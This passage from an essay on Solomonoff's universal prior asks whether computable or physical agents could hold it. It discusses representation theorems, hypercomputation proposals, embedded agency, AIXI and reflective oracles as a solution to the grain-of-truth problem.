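He proves that exactly one probability function then agrees with the comparisons, that it is computable, and that a program can compute it from them. The program divides the possibilities into two equally likely halves, then keeps halving each piece until it has 2^n equally likely pieces. It then compares the event whose probability it is computing with the first piece, the first two pieces, and so on. At most one of these comparisons can be a tie, so the program waits until no more than one remains unsettled.

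M does not meet the last assumption, even after normalisation, because it gives positive probability to single sequences, such as an endless string of zeros, which cannot be divided into less probable events. Adding independent tosses of a fair coin solves this. "All zeros, and the first toss is heads" is half as likely as "all zeros", and further tosses divide it again. Lopez-Wild's theorem then applies to events about the data and the coin together. No program can list all the strict comparisons that fit normalised M, because normalised M would then be computable, and it is not.

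The coin matters because comparisons among events in the data may be too coarse to fix a prior. For example, the prior discussed earlier gives an endless string of 0s the uncomputable probability h, and an endless string of 1s the probability 1−h. Suppose the first program on the list that defines h halts, so that h is above 1/2. A short program can then make every comparison between events in the data, because it only has to rank the 0s as more likely than the 1s. These comparisons fit h, but they fit 2/3 just as well. If a computable agent made only these comparisons, nothing about the agent would make its probability h rather than 2/3. Comparisons with a coin would fix the probability at h, but no program can supply all the comparisons that fit h.

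No program can always tell which of the two possible next bits is more likely under M, so a program can't even make all the comparisons within the data.

A defender of M could object to the coin. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) criticised representation theorems that assume such a rich supply of events, because rationality does not require that assumption. He also doubted results that assign people exact probabilities. Someone may have no opinion on whether rain is more likely than getting at least 11 heads in 16 tosses. Her beliefs might then give rain different lower and upper probabilities.

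An agent with unlimited time could have buying prices that match M exactly. Since a program can approach M(x) from below, the agent could eventually agree to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the data begin with x, at any price below M(x), and never agree to pay more. Its selling prices would not match M, because a seller needs to know that M(x) is below the price, and no program can always find this out. If every offer expires after an hour, the buying prices would not match M either, because the agent will pay no more than the lower bound it has found by then, which a program can compute.

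A similar result holds for utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles with known odds meet a few conditions, she acts as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Lopez-Wild adds the assumption that for every simple gamble, a program can list the gambles she strictly prefers to it and those she likes less. He proves that she then has a computable utility function, which a program can work out from her preferences. The calculation, which resembles the one with coins, gives one gamble the value 0 and a better one the value 1, and measures the others against mixtures of the two.

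This theorem takes the odds as given, so it doesn't show that anyone's prior is computable. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from a single set of preferences, and Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version of it to future work. The argument about priors doesn't require that version, only a single prize and an agent with a preference between staking it on rain and staking it on the coin.

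### Finitely many bets

M's defender can reply differently, because all these arguments involve infinitely many possible comparisons, but any person or machine will make only finitely many.

Any finite set of bets that fits M also fits a computable prior. For example, if the bets concern strings of between 1 and 20 bits, a program could contain a table of M's probabilities for all 2,097,150 of them, to as many decimal places as the bets require, and treat every later bit as a fair coin toss. There is no general method for producing such tables, but each one exists, and a program that contains it is an ordinary program. Finitely many bets can therefore never show that an agent's prior is M rather than a computable one.

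For any computable prior P and any finite set of bets, there is also a Solomonoff prior that agrees with P on all of the bets, except perhaps those that P treats as exactly fair. It comes from a universal machine that begins by reading the first k bits of its program. If they are all 0s, the machine runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it uses the rest as random bits to generate data with P's probabilities. The Solomonoff prior for this machine is an average of P, with weight 1 − 2^(−k), and an ordinary Solomonoff prior, with weight 2^(−k), so it agrees with P on these bets if k is large enough. More generally, Icard reports that the Solomonoff priors are exactly the weighted averages that give some weight to every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

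Someone who follows Laplace's rule, for example, could claim to have had a Solomonoff prior all along. Her rule never learns to predict alternating bits. A Solomonoff prior built from that rule with k set to two million does learn to predict them, but its forecasts almost exactly match hers until about two million bits have arrived. If she dies before then, nothing she did will be evidence against her claim.

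A finite record of bets can't establish whether an agent's prior is computable. Some philosophers doubt that even a complete set of preferences would be enough. Lyle Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, so an agent that can be represented as having a prior may not have one. Lopez-Wild (2026) argues in *Testing for Priors* that people working on common statistical problems are often unsure which prior best represents their beliefs, and he describes a method that yields several priors, each with a claim to be the best representation.

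Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit plus, but they also fit "quus", an operation Kripke defines that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are smaller than 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone now asks her for 68 plus 57, what makes it true that 125, rather than 5, agrees with what she meant before?

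Kripke argued that her existing disposition to say 125 does not make it true that she meant plus. He objected that dispositions are limited too, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. He thought it either circular or empty to appeal instead to what she would say with unlimited time and memory and no errors. Nobody knows what a person with an endlessly enlarged brain would say, and if "no errors" means that she would give the correct sum, the answer assumes that she meant plus.

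If this reply fails, there may be no fact about whether anyone's prior is computable, and Neth's objector has as much right to M as other people have to their priors. If it succeeds, it doesn't obviously help the objector. If an agent answers questions about bets by running a program that, given unlimited time and memory, would eventually answer every question, then its idealised answers are computable. By the coin argument, they fit a computable prior or none. The same idealisation that lets us say someone means plus rather than quus therefore counts against saying that the agent's prior is M.

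The objector could appeal to a stronger idealisation, in which he refines his estimates forever and his real beliefs are the values they approach. Addition doesn't require this, because an ideal adder finishes any sum in finite time, and more time would not change her answer. But an ideal agent that approximates M's prediction may never be able to tell that it has finished. The objector has to say that his beliefs are the limit of a series of answers, even though he is never disposed to give that limit as his answer.

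### Using the prior as a standard of correction

The objector can avoid this difficulty by appealing to how he revises his answers. Good distinguished the probabilities people show in their behaviour from those they reach by using a theory to make their judgments consistent. Icard's example is a doctor whose patient has a sore throat, which may come from a virus or from strep. She may begin with a gut feeling, then look up the statistics and apply Bayes's theorem. If the result differs from her first impression, she changes her mind. Solomonoff gave M a similar role when he wrote, in a passage Neth quotes, that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems".

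A computable agent can use M in this way, and doing so affects what it does. Suppose two forecasters have seen the same data and both give the next bit a probability of 0.4 of being 1. One takes M as her standard. The other's prior counts only programs that print their output within a million steps. A colleague then shows them a 7-bit program that takes a billion steps to print the data followed by a 1. The forecaster who uses M raises her probability to 2/3, as in the previous section, while the other keeps his at 0.4. They assigned the same probability before seeing the program, but they were already disposed to respond to it differently.

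This is a better reason to call M her prior than endorsement alone. She needs no uncomputable powers to accept such corrections, since she can check each new program by running it. If she searches through programs forever, her estimates of M(x) converge to its true value. Her finite search procedure fully determines that limit, even though she could never write down all of M's values. Kripke's puzzle can still arise over which procedure she is following. The puzzle is easier to answer for a computer whose program someone can read. But Kripke thought it arises for machines too, because a real machine can break down and its parts alone don't determine what counts as a breakdown.

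But her forecasts still come from computable estimates, so they don't have M's guarantees. By Ramsey's test, her probabilities at any moment are the ones she is prepared to act on, which are her estimates. M determines which changes to them she regards as corrections, including corrections she will never discover. The objector can therefore call his approximations tools, since he would replace them if he found better ones. His claim that they are not his probabilities is weaker, because he has no others to bet with.

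## Whether a physical machine could go beyond computation

Most of the arguments against having M as a prior assume that a program could produce the agent's answers. If an agent could use a physical process that does what no program can, those arguments would fail. Neth's premise about physical agents is therefore partly a claim about physics.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

According to the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a definite procedure. The physical Church–Turing thesis extends this claim to physical systems. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three versions. On the modest version, physical computing systems compute only functions that a Turing machine can compute. On the bold version, a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.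 The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can answer every yes-or-no question about a physical system's behaviour, such as whether the solar system will stay stable forever.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* restricts the modest version to processes that someone could use. A user must be able to choose the input, read the output without error and get the same result again. A rule independent of the device must specify what the output should be. The device must also be possible to build and must not break down before it finishes.

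The modest thesis is enough to rule out an agent adopting M. An agent that answered every question about bets in accordance with M would be a usable device, because anyone could ask it a question and read the answer, and the definition of M would supply the rule relating the two.

Much of the support for the thesis is that nobody has found an exception. Every computer built so far computes only Turing-computable functions. Quantum computers solve some problems much faster, but they compute no functions that a Turing machine can't. The logician Robin Gandy also derived the thesis from assumptions about physics, including that information travels at a limited speed and that a limited region of space holds a limited amount of information. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) proved a quantum version of his result in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*.

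*The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) explains why the argument needs limits on both information density and signal speed. Suppose a server divides an endless search among infinitely many machines, each of which checks one case and reports back. If a small region could hold unlimited information, all the machines could fit close to the server, and if signals had unlimited speed, their distance from it wouldn't matter. With both limits, only finitely many machines can report by any given deadline.

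The thesis remains an empirical hypothesis, which would be true under some laws of physics and false under others. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) derives from it a limit on how fast anything in nature can grow. Suppose that some measurable quantity in year n always exceeded the longest running time of any n-bit program that eventually stops, which mathematicians call a busy beaver number. To find out whether an n-bit program stops, one could wait n years, read the quantity and run the program for that many steps. A program still running after that would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, so if the thesis is true, no such quantity exists.

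Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any version of the thesis is true. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) observes that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer (a machine that computes an uncomputable function) to be physically realizable, and attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis. That explanation is circular, since a working hypercomputer would refute the physical thesis. The difficulties that each proposal runs into are better evidence.

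### Random bits

Suppose a detector next to a radioactive sample records a 1 for each second in which an atom decays and a 0 for each second in which none does. If the decays are genuinely random, then with probability 1 no program can print the endless record. Copeland and Shagrir accept that the bold thesis is false if the universe allows genuine randomness and unlimited memory. But the detector doesn't compute anything in the usable sense, because nobody can choose which question it answers, and a second run gives a different record.

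*Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) proved that giving a Turing machine a coin to toss doesn't let it compute any new functions, provided that the coin's bias is computable. *Using biased coins as oracles* (Ord and Kieu) describes how an ordinary program can compute the same function without a coin. Suppose a machine with a coin gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. The program follows every possible sequence of tosses and keeps a running total of the probability of the sequences that have led to each answer. Eventually one answer's total passes 1/2, and that answer must be right because the wrong answers have a combined probability of at most 1/3.

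Randomness can still give an agent an uncomputable prior. Suppose an agent treats each bit of its data as independently 1 with probability r. It chooses the binary digits of r by tossing a fair coin whenever it needs another digit, and records the results so that its answers stay consistent. With enough memory, it can calculate any of its probabilities to any precision. Yet with probability 1, no program can compute r.

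Taken literally, Neth's premise fails for this agent. One could object that the agent at any point has tossed for only finitely many digits, so it never has a complete prior. In any case, this method can't produce M, because M's values don't depend on the tosses, and by the 1956 theorem no amount of tossing gives a reliable way to find them. The agent also can't check that its tosses are random, since any finite record of them could also be the output of a program.

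### A coin with an uncomputable bias

The 1956 theorem doesn't cover coins whose bias is uncomputable. Ord and Kieu show that such a coin could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability h, the uncomputable number whose binary digits record which programs halt. An agent could estimate h by tossing the coin many times and counting heads, then use the digits of h to calculate M.

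The number of tosses needed rises quickly with the accuracy required. After n tosses, the variance of the observed proportion of heads is at most 1/(4n). Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the chance of an error of 2^(−k) or more is at most 4^k/(4n). To keep this chance below 2^(−j), Ord and Kieu's method uses 2^(j+2k−2) tosses, so each further binary digit of accuracy requires four times as many. With a one in 1,024 chance of error, an accuracy of 2^(−10) takes about 270 million tosses. An accuracy of 2^(−50) takes about 3 × 10^32, which would last 10 quadrillion years at a billion tosses per second. Long runs of equal digits can also leave earlier digits uncertain. If the estimate is 0.01111111 and may be off by 1/16, the true value could begin with 0.011 or 0.100, so even the first digit is unknown.

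*Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) proves that classical and quantum machines with limited memory can gain only a limited amount from a coin with a specially chosen bias.

A physical constant with an uncomputable value could serve the same purpose as the coin. Quantum mechanics limits how finely a distance can be measured, but tossing a coin avoids this limit because each toss is a crude measurement and the accuracy comes from the number of tosses. Ord and Kieu suggest using quantum systems with two possible outcomes as the coins. Measuring such a system destroys its state, so the experimenter would need a new system for each toss, and the systems' biases would have to average out to the right number.

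That average could easily be uncomputable, since almost all real numbers are. An agent could use the average as its probability for each bit, and would then have an uncomputable prior without needing to choose or know the number. But an arbitrary uncomputable number doesn't solve the halting problem. To get M, the agent needs a number such as h, and Ord and Kieu doubt that anyone could control the apparatus well enough. Setting the dial to h also seems to require knowing the digits of h beforehand.

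Suppose someone nevertheless sells a coin and claims that its bias is h. The buyer can test part of this claim. She can get lower bounds on h by running programs and watching which ones halt, and if the proportion of heads settles clearly below one of these bounds, the seller is wrong. If the coin indicates that the 50th program halts, she can run it and may see it halt, but if the coin indicates that it never halts, running it can't confirm this, though she may sometimes find a proof. A coin whose bias matches h for the first thousand digits and has only zeros after that would also pass any test she could carry out, and its bias is computable.

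### Endless time near a black hole

General relativity offers a different route. In some spacetimes, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run forever while a traveller, after a finite time on their own clock, reaches a point where the computer's entire infinite run lies in the past. One example is an idealised rotating black hole, where the computer stays outside and the traveller falls towards a second horizon inside the first.

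Copeland and Shagrir describe how the traveller and the computer could solve the halting problem. The traveller writes down 0 for "never halts" and sends the computer a program to simulate. The computer signals back only if the program halts, and the traveller then changes the 0 to a 1. By the end of the trip, the answer is correct either way. They could use the same method for M. To find out whether M(x) is above 0.3, the computer would keep raising its estimate of M(x) from below and signal if the estimate passed 0.3.

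Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, questions whether an infinite computation can have a result. He considers an imaginary machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before, and so finishes infinitely many steps in finite time. There is no last step, so the description of the steps doesn't determine what the machine displays afterwards. He argues that adding a rule that the display keeps its final state leads to absurd results, such as an answer to whether the last digit of π is odd or even. This is a serious problem for displays that change forever. But a halting signal changes a display at most once, so it seems consistent to suppose that the display stays as it is.

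The physical objections are harder to answer. The computer needs unlimited memory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that a machine running forever will break down with probability 1. The inner horizon may also destroy the traveller. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* acknowledges that small disturbances grow without limit there, but points to calculations in which the tidal forces remain finite, so a traveller might survive.

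Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that quantum effects prevent the scheme. A black hole slowly evaporates, so it lasts forever only if radiation at the same temperature surrounds it and replaces what it loses. The computer sits in this radiation, and over an infinite time it will almost certainly meet a particle with enough energy to destroy it. Its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, but remains finite. Borsten and Kim also appeal to a proposed principle of quantum gravity under which the traveller burns up at the inner horizon. Parts of their case rest on conjectures, and they leave aside travellers that consist only of information.

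They find similar limits elsewhere. In ordinary flat space, a traveller who accelerates ages more slowly than a computer that doesn't, so the computer gets extra time. But acceleration makes empty space appear hot to the traveller. A traveller who can survive a temperature T can speed up the computation by a factor of at most e^(πTτ) over a time τ, in units where temperature is measured as a frequency. At room temperature, this allows a factor of roughly e^(10^14) in one second. A finite speed-up, however large, makes no new functions computable, because the computer still has only a finite time to run.

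If the traveller came back with answers, she would have the same problem as the buyer of the coin. A machine that runs each program for 10^100 steps, and reports that it never halts if it is still running, would pass all her tests unless one of the tested programs halted later. She would have to rely on the theory of how the device works, just as people trust many physical laws well beyond the cases they have tested. Similarly, an agent with a working device could have M as its prior without being able to verify that it does.

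### What finite machines can do

Physics seems to impose much tighter limits than the Church–Turing thesis does. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape. Borsten and Kim point out that a computer with finite memory is only a finite automaton, a weaker machine with a fixed number of possible states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same is true of recurrent neural networks with finitely many units and connection weights of limited precision.

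A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, so if its forecast depends only on its state, it can make at most 2^b different forecasts. Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of 2/3 after one 1, 3/4 after two, 4/5 after three, and so on, with a new value every time. No finite machine can follow the rule forever, even though the arithmetic is simple.

*Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits since it began. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that the future capacity of any computer is also finite if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

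Laplace's rule would be feasible in practice, because a machine needs only about 400 bits to count to 10^120. Many other computable priors are infeasible. A table with a separate probability for every string of up to 300 bits would have about 4 × 10^90 entries, which is more than the number of bits in the universe. If a prior takes 2^n steps to calculate for n bits of data, then calculating it for 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text, would take more steps than the universe's total number of operations.

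This weakens Neth's premise as a way of singling out M. If an agent can have only those priors that it could calculate for all possible data, then M is ruled out, but so are Laplace's rule and almost every other computable prior. Laplace's rule is allowed only if we ignore the limits on memory. One can still justify this exception without making a similar one for M, because more memory lets a machine carry on with the instructions it already has, whereas no finite set of instructions calculates M's values, even with unlimited memory. But this is a reason for choosing one idealisation over another, and it doesn't follow from what physical agents can do.

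### If a halting oracle existed

If one of these devices worked, an agent could use it as a halting oracle to find M(x). The agent could write a program that raises its estimate of M(x) from below and stops if the estimate passes 1/2, then ask the oracle whether the program ever stops. It could then move the threshold to the middle of the remaining range and ask again, as in the earlier comparisons between rain and coin tosses. Each answer would halve the range, so twenty questions would give M(x) to within about a millionth. The agent could make all its bets according to M and update correctly on evidence.

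Dai pointed out that a Bayesian isn't supposed to change its prior, so an agent that started with a computable prior and later built an oracle shouldn't simply switch to M. He suggested that the agent and its oracle might together count as an extended agent with an uncomputable prior, but he left the question open.

An agent with an oracle would also have less reason to want M. A program that could consult the oracle could print M's diagonal sequence, which M would never learn but another agent with an oracle could predict perfectly. The most general prior for such agents is a new one that replaces ordinary programs with programs that can consult the oracle. Putnam's diagonal argument applies again, so no program with this oracle can compute the new prior.

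Computing the new prior takes a stronger oracle, which can tell whether programs that use the first oracle halt. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) describes a hierarchy of imaginary spacetime computers of this kind, devised by the physicist Mark Hogarth. Each machine can settle statements of arithmetic one level more complex than the machine before it can. Another machine can settle all of arithmetic, but the diagonal argument applies to it too. Reflective oracles, which the next section describes, avoid this regress by answering some questions at random.

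Dai found a similar regress for priors that someone can define but not necessarily compute. Given any definable prior P, take, for each n, the first object whose probability under P is vastly smaller than 1/3^n. A second prior raises these probabilities to about 1/3^n and otherwise follows P. P can't dominate the second prior, because no fixed fraction of the second prior's probabilities stays below P's for every n. Defining the second prior takes at most a slightly richer language than defining P, so no definable prior dominates all the others.

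### Can M allow for an uncomputable world?

Dai's original complaint was that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe. A person can wonder whether the world contains a halting oracle, and good evidence might convince them that it does, but M seems to give the possibility no weight.

M allows for uncomputable data, because some of its programs copy random bits to the output, but it treats such data as noise. Suppose a beacon in the sky flashes the digits of h, one per night, forever. A machine fed with fair coin tosses has zero probability of printing exactly this sequence, since otherwise a program could compute the sequence. M therefore gives the sequence probability zero, whereas an astronomer might give it an initial probability of one in a million and raise that probability as the digits come in.

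Yudkowsky replied that M competes with computable reasoners and doesn't need to contain a description of the world. The astronomer can't calculate h either. She can run the next program for a while and predict a 1 if it halts, or predict a 0 if she finds a proof that it never will. Both methods are computable, so M includes a program that makes the same forecasts.

Defenders of M have since taken this further by treating its programs as methods of reasoning rather than as possible worlds. Once the beacon's digits have arrived, the astronomer can use them to predict other things. If they indicate that a certain search will never succeed, she can bet against anyone still searching. M includes programs that read the digits from past data and use them in the same way. If her method takes 1,000 bits to write down, her total score can exceed M's by only about 1,000 points, even if she is right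 about the beacon. M can therefore match her predictions without containing her hypothesis. This may not be enough for someone who wants a prior to express beliefs about what exists, because nothing in M corresponds to the astronomer's growing confidence that the digits are those of h.

Dai replied that a bounded loss of score does not guarantee good decisions. In his first example, a being with a hypercomputer always chooses the opposite of M's best guess, so M is always wrong, while someone who says "0" every time is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that M's probabilities would move so close to 1/2 that its total score would fall only a finite amount behind that of a forecaster who treated the bits as fair coin tosses. He considered total score a fairer test than counting mistakes against an opponent designed to cause them.

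Dai then proposed a game without an opponent. The data are runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the run lengths are busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. In each round, a player can bet on 0 and win 1 if the bit is a 0, or bet on 1 and win 2^(−100) whatever happens. A person who knows how the sequence works can see that she should always take the small certain prize after the first few rounds. Someone who uses M will sometimes bet on 0 at points that are easy to describe, such as when a run reaches twice the length of the previous one. M gives a 0 at such points a probability above 2^(−100), but later runs never end there. Over an endless game, the lost prizes add up to infinity.

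The losing bets become extremely rare, and Dai offered a second sequence with slower growth to address this. His examples seem to show that M's guarantee about scores doesn't extend to every kind of payoff. But they require an uncomputable sequence and an endless game, so they are weak evidence that anyone would lose by following M in practice.

Yudkowsky's reply also depends on the premise that physical agents are computable. If every agent is computable, no agent can outscore M by more than a fixed amount, but no agent can calculate M either. An agent with a halting oracle could calculate M, but it could also query the oracle before each forecast, whereas M can use only the answers already in its data. On M's diagonal sequence, such an agent could outscore M by an unlimited amount.

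## Agents that are part of the world they predict

An agent with a halting oracle could calculate M and use it to bet, but the agent would be part of the world it was betting on. M's hypotheses are ordinary programs, so none of them fully describes a world that contains such an agent. People and computers are also part of the worlds they predict, and this would restrict their priors even if they could compute anything.

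### Smaller than the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to predict. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it, and it may contain copies of her or other agents who are thinking about her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

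Emmy has to be smaller than her world. A textbook Bayesian begins with a collection of complete descriptions of the world and discards those the evidence rules out. Emmy can't store even one such description, because it would have to include a full description of Emmy, which would already take up all the space in her head.

A short description of the world might still be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant allow that Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the universe's initial state, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. To do an ordinary Bayesian update when she sees rain, she needs to know how probable each hypothesis made it, and she may have no way of finding out. Logical induction, which a later section describes, is one attempt to reason in this situation.

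An agent sometimes can't predict events in its own world that an outside observer could predict easily. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road, whose builders will look at her map and then build something else. Any map she gives them will be wrong because the route depends on it, and a halting oracle wouldn't help her. But if the builders follow a simple rule, such as turning left wherever the map shows a right turn, an onlooker who has seen the map could predict the route exactly.

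Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that the prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the process that generates the data. An agent that can't describe its world will often lack such a prior. Its total prediction score still can't fall more than a fixed amount behind that of any hypothesis it considers. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that its beliefs may never settle, and that its estimates of averages and causes may be badly wrong.

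Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin lands heads either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head triples her odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are six ahead, she favours 3/4 by 729 to 1. With a fair coin, heads and tails will each be six ahead infinitely often, so she will keep switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

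### AIXI's missing hypothesis

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent that plans with a universal prior. In each round, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its prior, a version of M for this setting, covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward, with later rewards discounted. Demski and Garrabrant use it as their model of Alexei because it is uncomputable but expects its environment to be computable.

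Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses. A program can approach the probabilities in AIXI's prior from below, but it can't do the same for AIXI's choices, which depend on comparing expected rewards. For example, in a game that rewards guessing the next bit correctly, an agent that plans with M has to pick the more probable bit, and no program can always do that. AIXI therefore doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI, and it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict them.

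M's bound on lost score also holds for AIXI's predictions, whatever the world is like. But the theorems about how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant knew of no comparable result without that assumption.

### Two predictors playing matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose they play forever, remember every round, and care only about winning the current one.

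Anna and Ben could each try to predict the other by running the other's program. Anna's program would then run Ben's, which would run Anna's, and so on forever, so neither would ever show a coin.

Suppose instead that each has a prior over how the whole game will go, and that neither chooses at random. Anna shows the side she thinks Ben is more likely to show. Ben shows the opposite of the side he thinks Anna is more likely to show. Whoever loses a round gave the other player's move a probability of at most 1/2, so each loss at least halves the probability that the loser's prior gives to the game so far. At least one player loses infinitely often, and that player's prior gives the actual game a probability of zero.

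This argument doesn't depend on computability, so it applies whether both players are small programs on a laptop or both have halting oracles. It also gives another proof that M leaves out the agents that use it. If Anna and Ben both use M, their game must be uncomputable, because M gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

The players can escape by choosing at random. If each tosses a fair coin and believes that the other does too, both beliefs are correct and neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. But if Anna is a Bayesian who thinks Ben will show heads with probability 0.501, she should always show heads rather than toss a coin. She will toss a coin only if her beliefs leave her exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and it isn't obvious how two players who are learning about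 each other would both come to have such beliefs.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game will eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find priors that meet this condition. This requires a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategies in the set their opponents are using.

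*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of strategies that works. Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects her opponent to defect first in round 20 may do best to defect first in round 19, and the set already contains a strategy that does this. But a prior over these strategies leaves out almost everything a real opponent might do.

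Such a set is hard to enlarge. If Anna's best strategy is missing, adding it to the strategies Ben considers possible changes Ben's beliefs and perhaps his best strategy. Adding Ben's new strategy may then change Anna's, and so on. The set of all possible strategies includes every best strategy, but it is too large for any prior to give every member a positive probability. According to Wyeth and colleagues, finding a rich set that works took 22 years.

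### Reflective oracles

The solution uses reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself, which avoids the regress of ever stronger oracles that halting oracles lead to.

Each question specifies a program, an input and a number p between 0 and 1. The program can toss coins and put its own questions to the oracle. The question is whether the program prints 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle has to follow these rules:

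- If the probability is greater than p, it says yes, and if the probability is less than p, it says no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of saying yes.
- If the program sometimes runs forever without printing anything, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1 in some fixed way. For a program that prints 1 half the time and 0 three tenths of the time, it may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.7.

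Random answers let the oracle handle questions for which any fixed answer would be wrong. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle indicates. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, so the answer is wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules then allow a random answer. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7.

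A graph shows why a consistent answer exists. Let r be the chance that the oracle says yes to the liar's original question, so the liar prints 1 with probability 1−r. If r is less than 1/2, the oracle must always say yes. If r is greater than 1/2, it must always say no. If r is exactly 1/2, it may say yes with any probability. The graph has r on the horizontal axis and the allowed chances of saying yes on the vertical axis. It stays at 1 until r reaches 1/2, then drops vertically to 0 and stays there. An answer is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, because the allowed chance equals r there. The diagonal must cross the vertical drop. If the oracle couldn't answer at random, there would be a gap instead of a drop, and the diagonal would pass through it.

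The general proof handles every possible question at once. It considers infinite lists that give the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question. Any such list determines how every program behaves, and the programs' behaviour determines which lists the rules allow. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, shows that at least one list is allowed by the behaviour it produces. The theorem applies only if the allowed values have no gaps, so the proof relies on the oracle's freedom in answering questions about exact ties and programs that never print. The original proof shows that such a list exists but not how to find it.

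In matching pennies, Anna's program can now use the oracle to check whether Ben's program shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, and show heads if the oracle returns yes. Ben's program runs the same check on Anna's, and shows tails if the oracle returns yes. If Ben were more likely to show heads, Anna would always show heads, so Ben would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that Ben favours tails, or that Anna favours either side, leads to a similar contradiction, so each must show heads with probability exactly 1/2. Neither program tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

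The oracle also prevents the endless simulation, because Anna's program never has to run Ben's. It can estimate the probability that Ben's program shows heads by asking the oracle questions that each halve the range, as in the earlier comparisons between rain and coin tosses.

### A prior that includes its own users

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to give the first general solution to the grain-of-truth problem. They considered all strategies that coin-tossing programs can carry out with the help of one reflective oracle, which include every computable strategy. Listing the programs now gives a list of complete strategies, even if some programs get stuck, because the oracle supplies the missing probabilities.

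Wyeth and colleagues correct and extend this work. In their view, the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on players who don't know which game they are playing. Their proof requires that a program with the oracle can use a prior over all these strategies and find the best response to it.

If the weights on the strategies add up to less than 1, as Solomonoff's do, then the prior's predictions, like M's, are fractions whose numerator and denominator a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a program that contains its own code. The program uses the oracle to find, to any precision, the probability it has itself assigned to the data so far, and then divides by that probability. The resulting prior dominates every strategy in the set, and it also belongs to the set because a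 program with the oracle produces it.

To choose between two actions A and B, the player's program describes another program that prints 1 with probability (1 + V(A) − V(B))/2, where V is the expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The player's program then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If V(A) is 0.7 and V(B) is 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the player chooses A. Estimating the two values wouldn't always be enough, because no finite precision can confirm an exact tie. The oracle always answers, and in a tie either answer is fine because both actions have the same expected reward.

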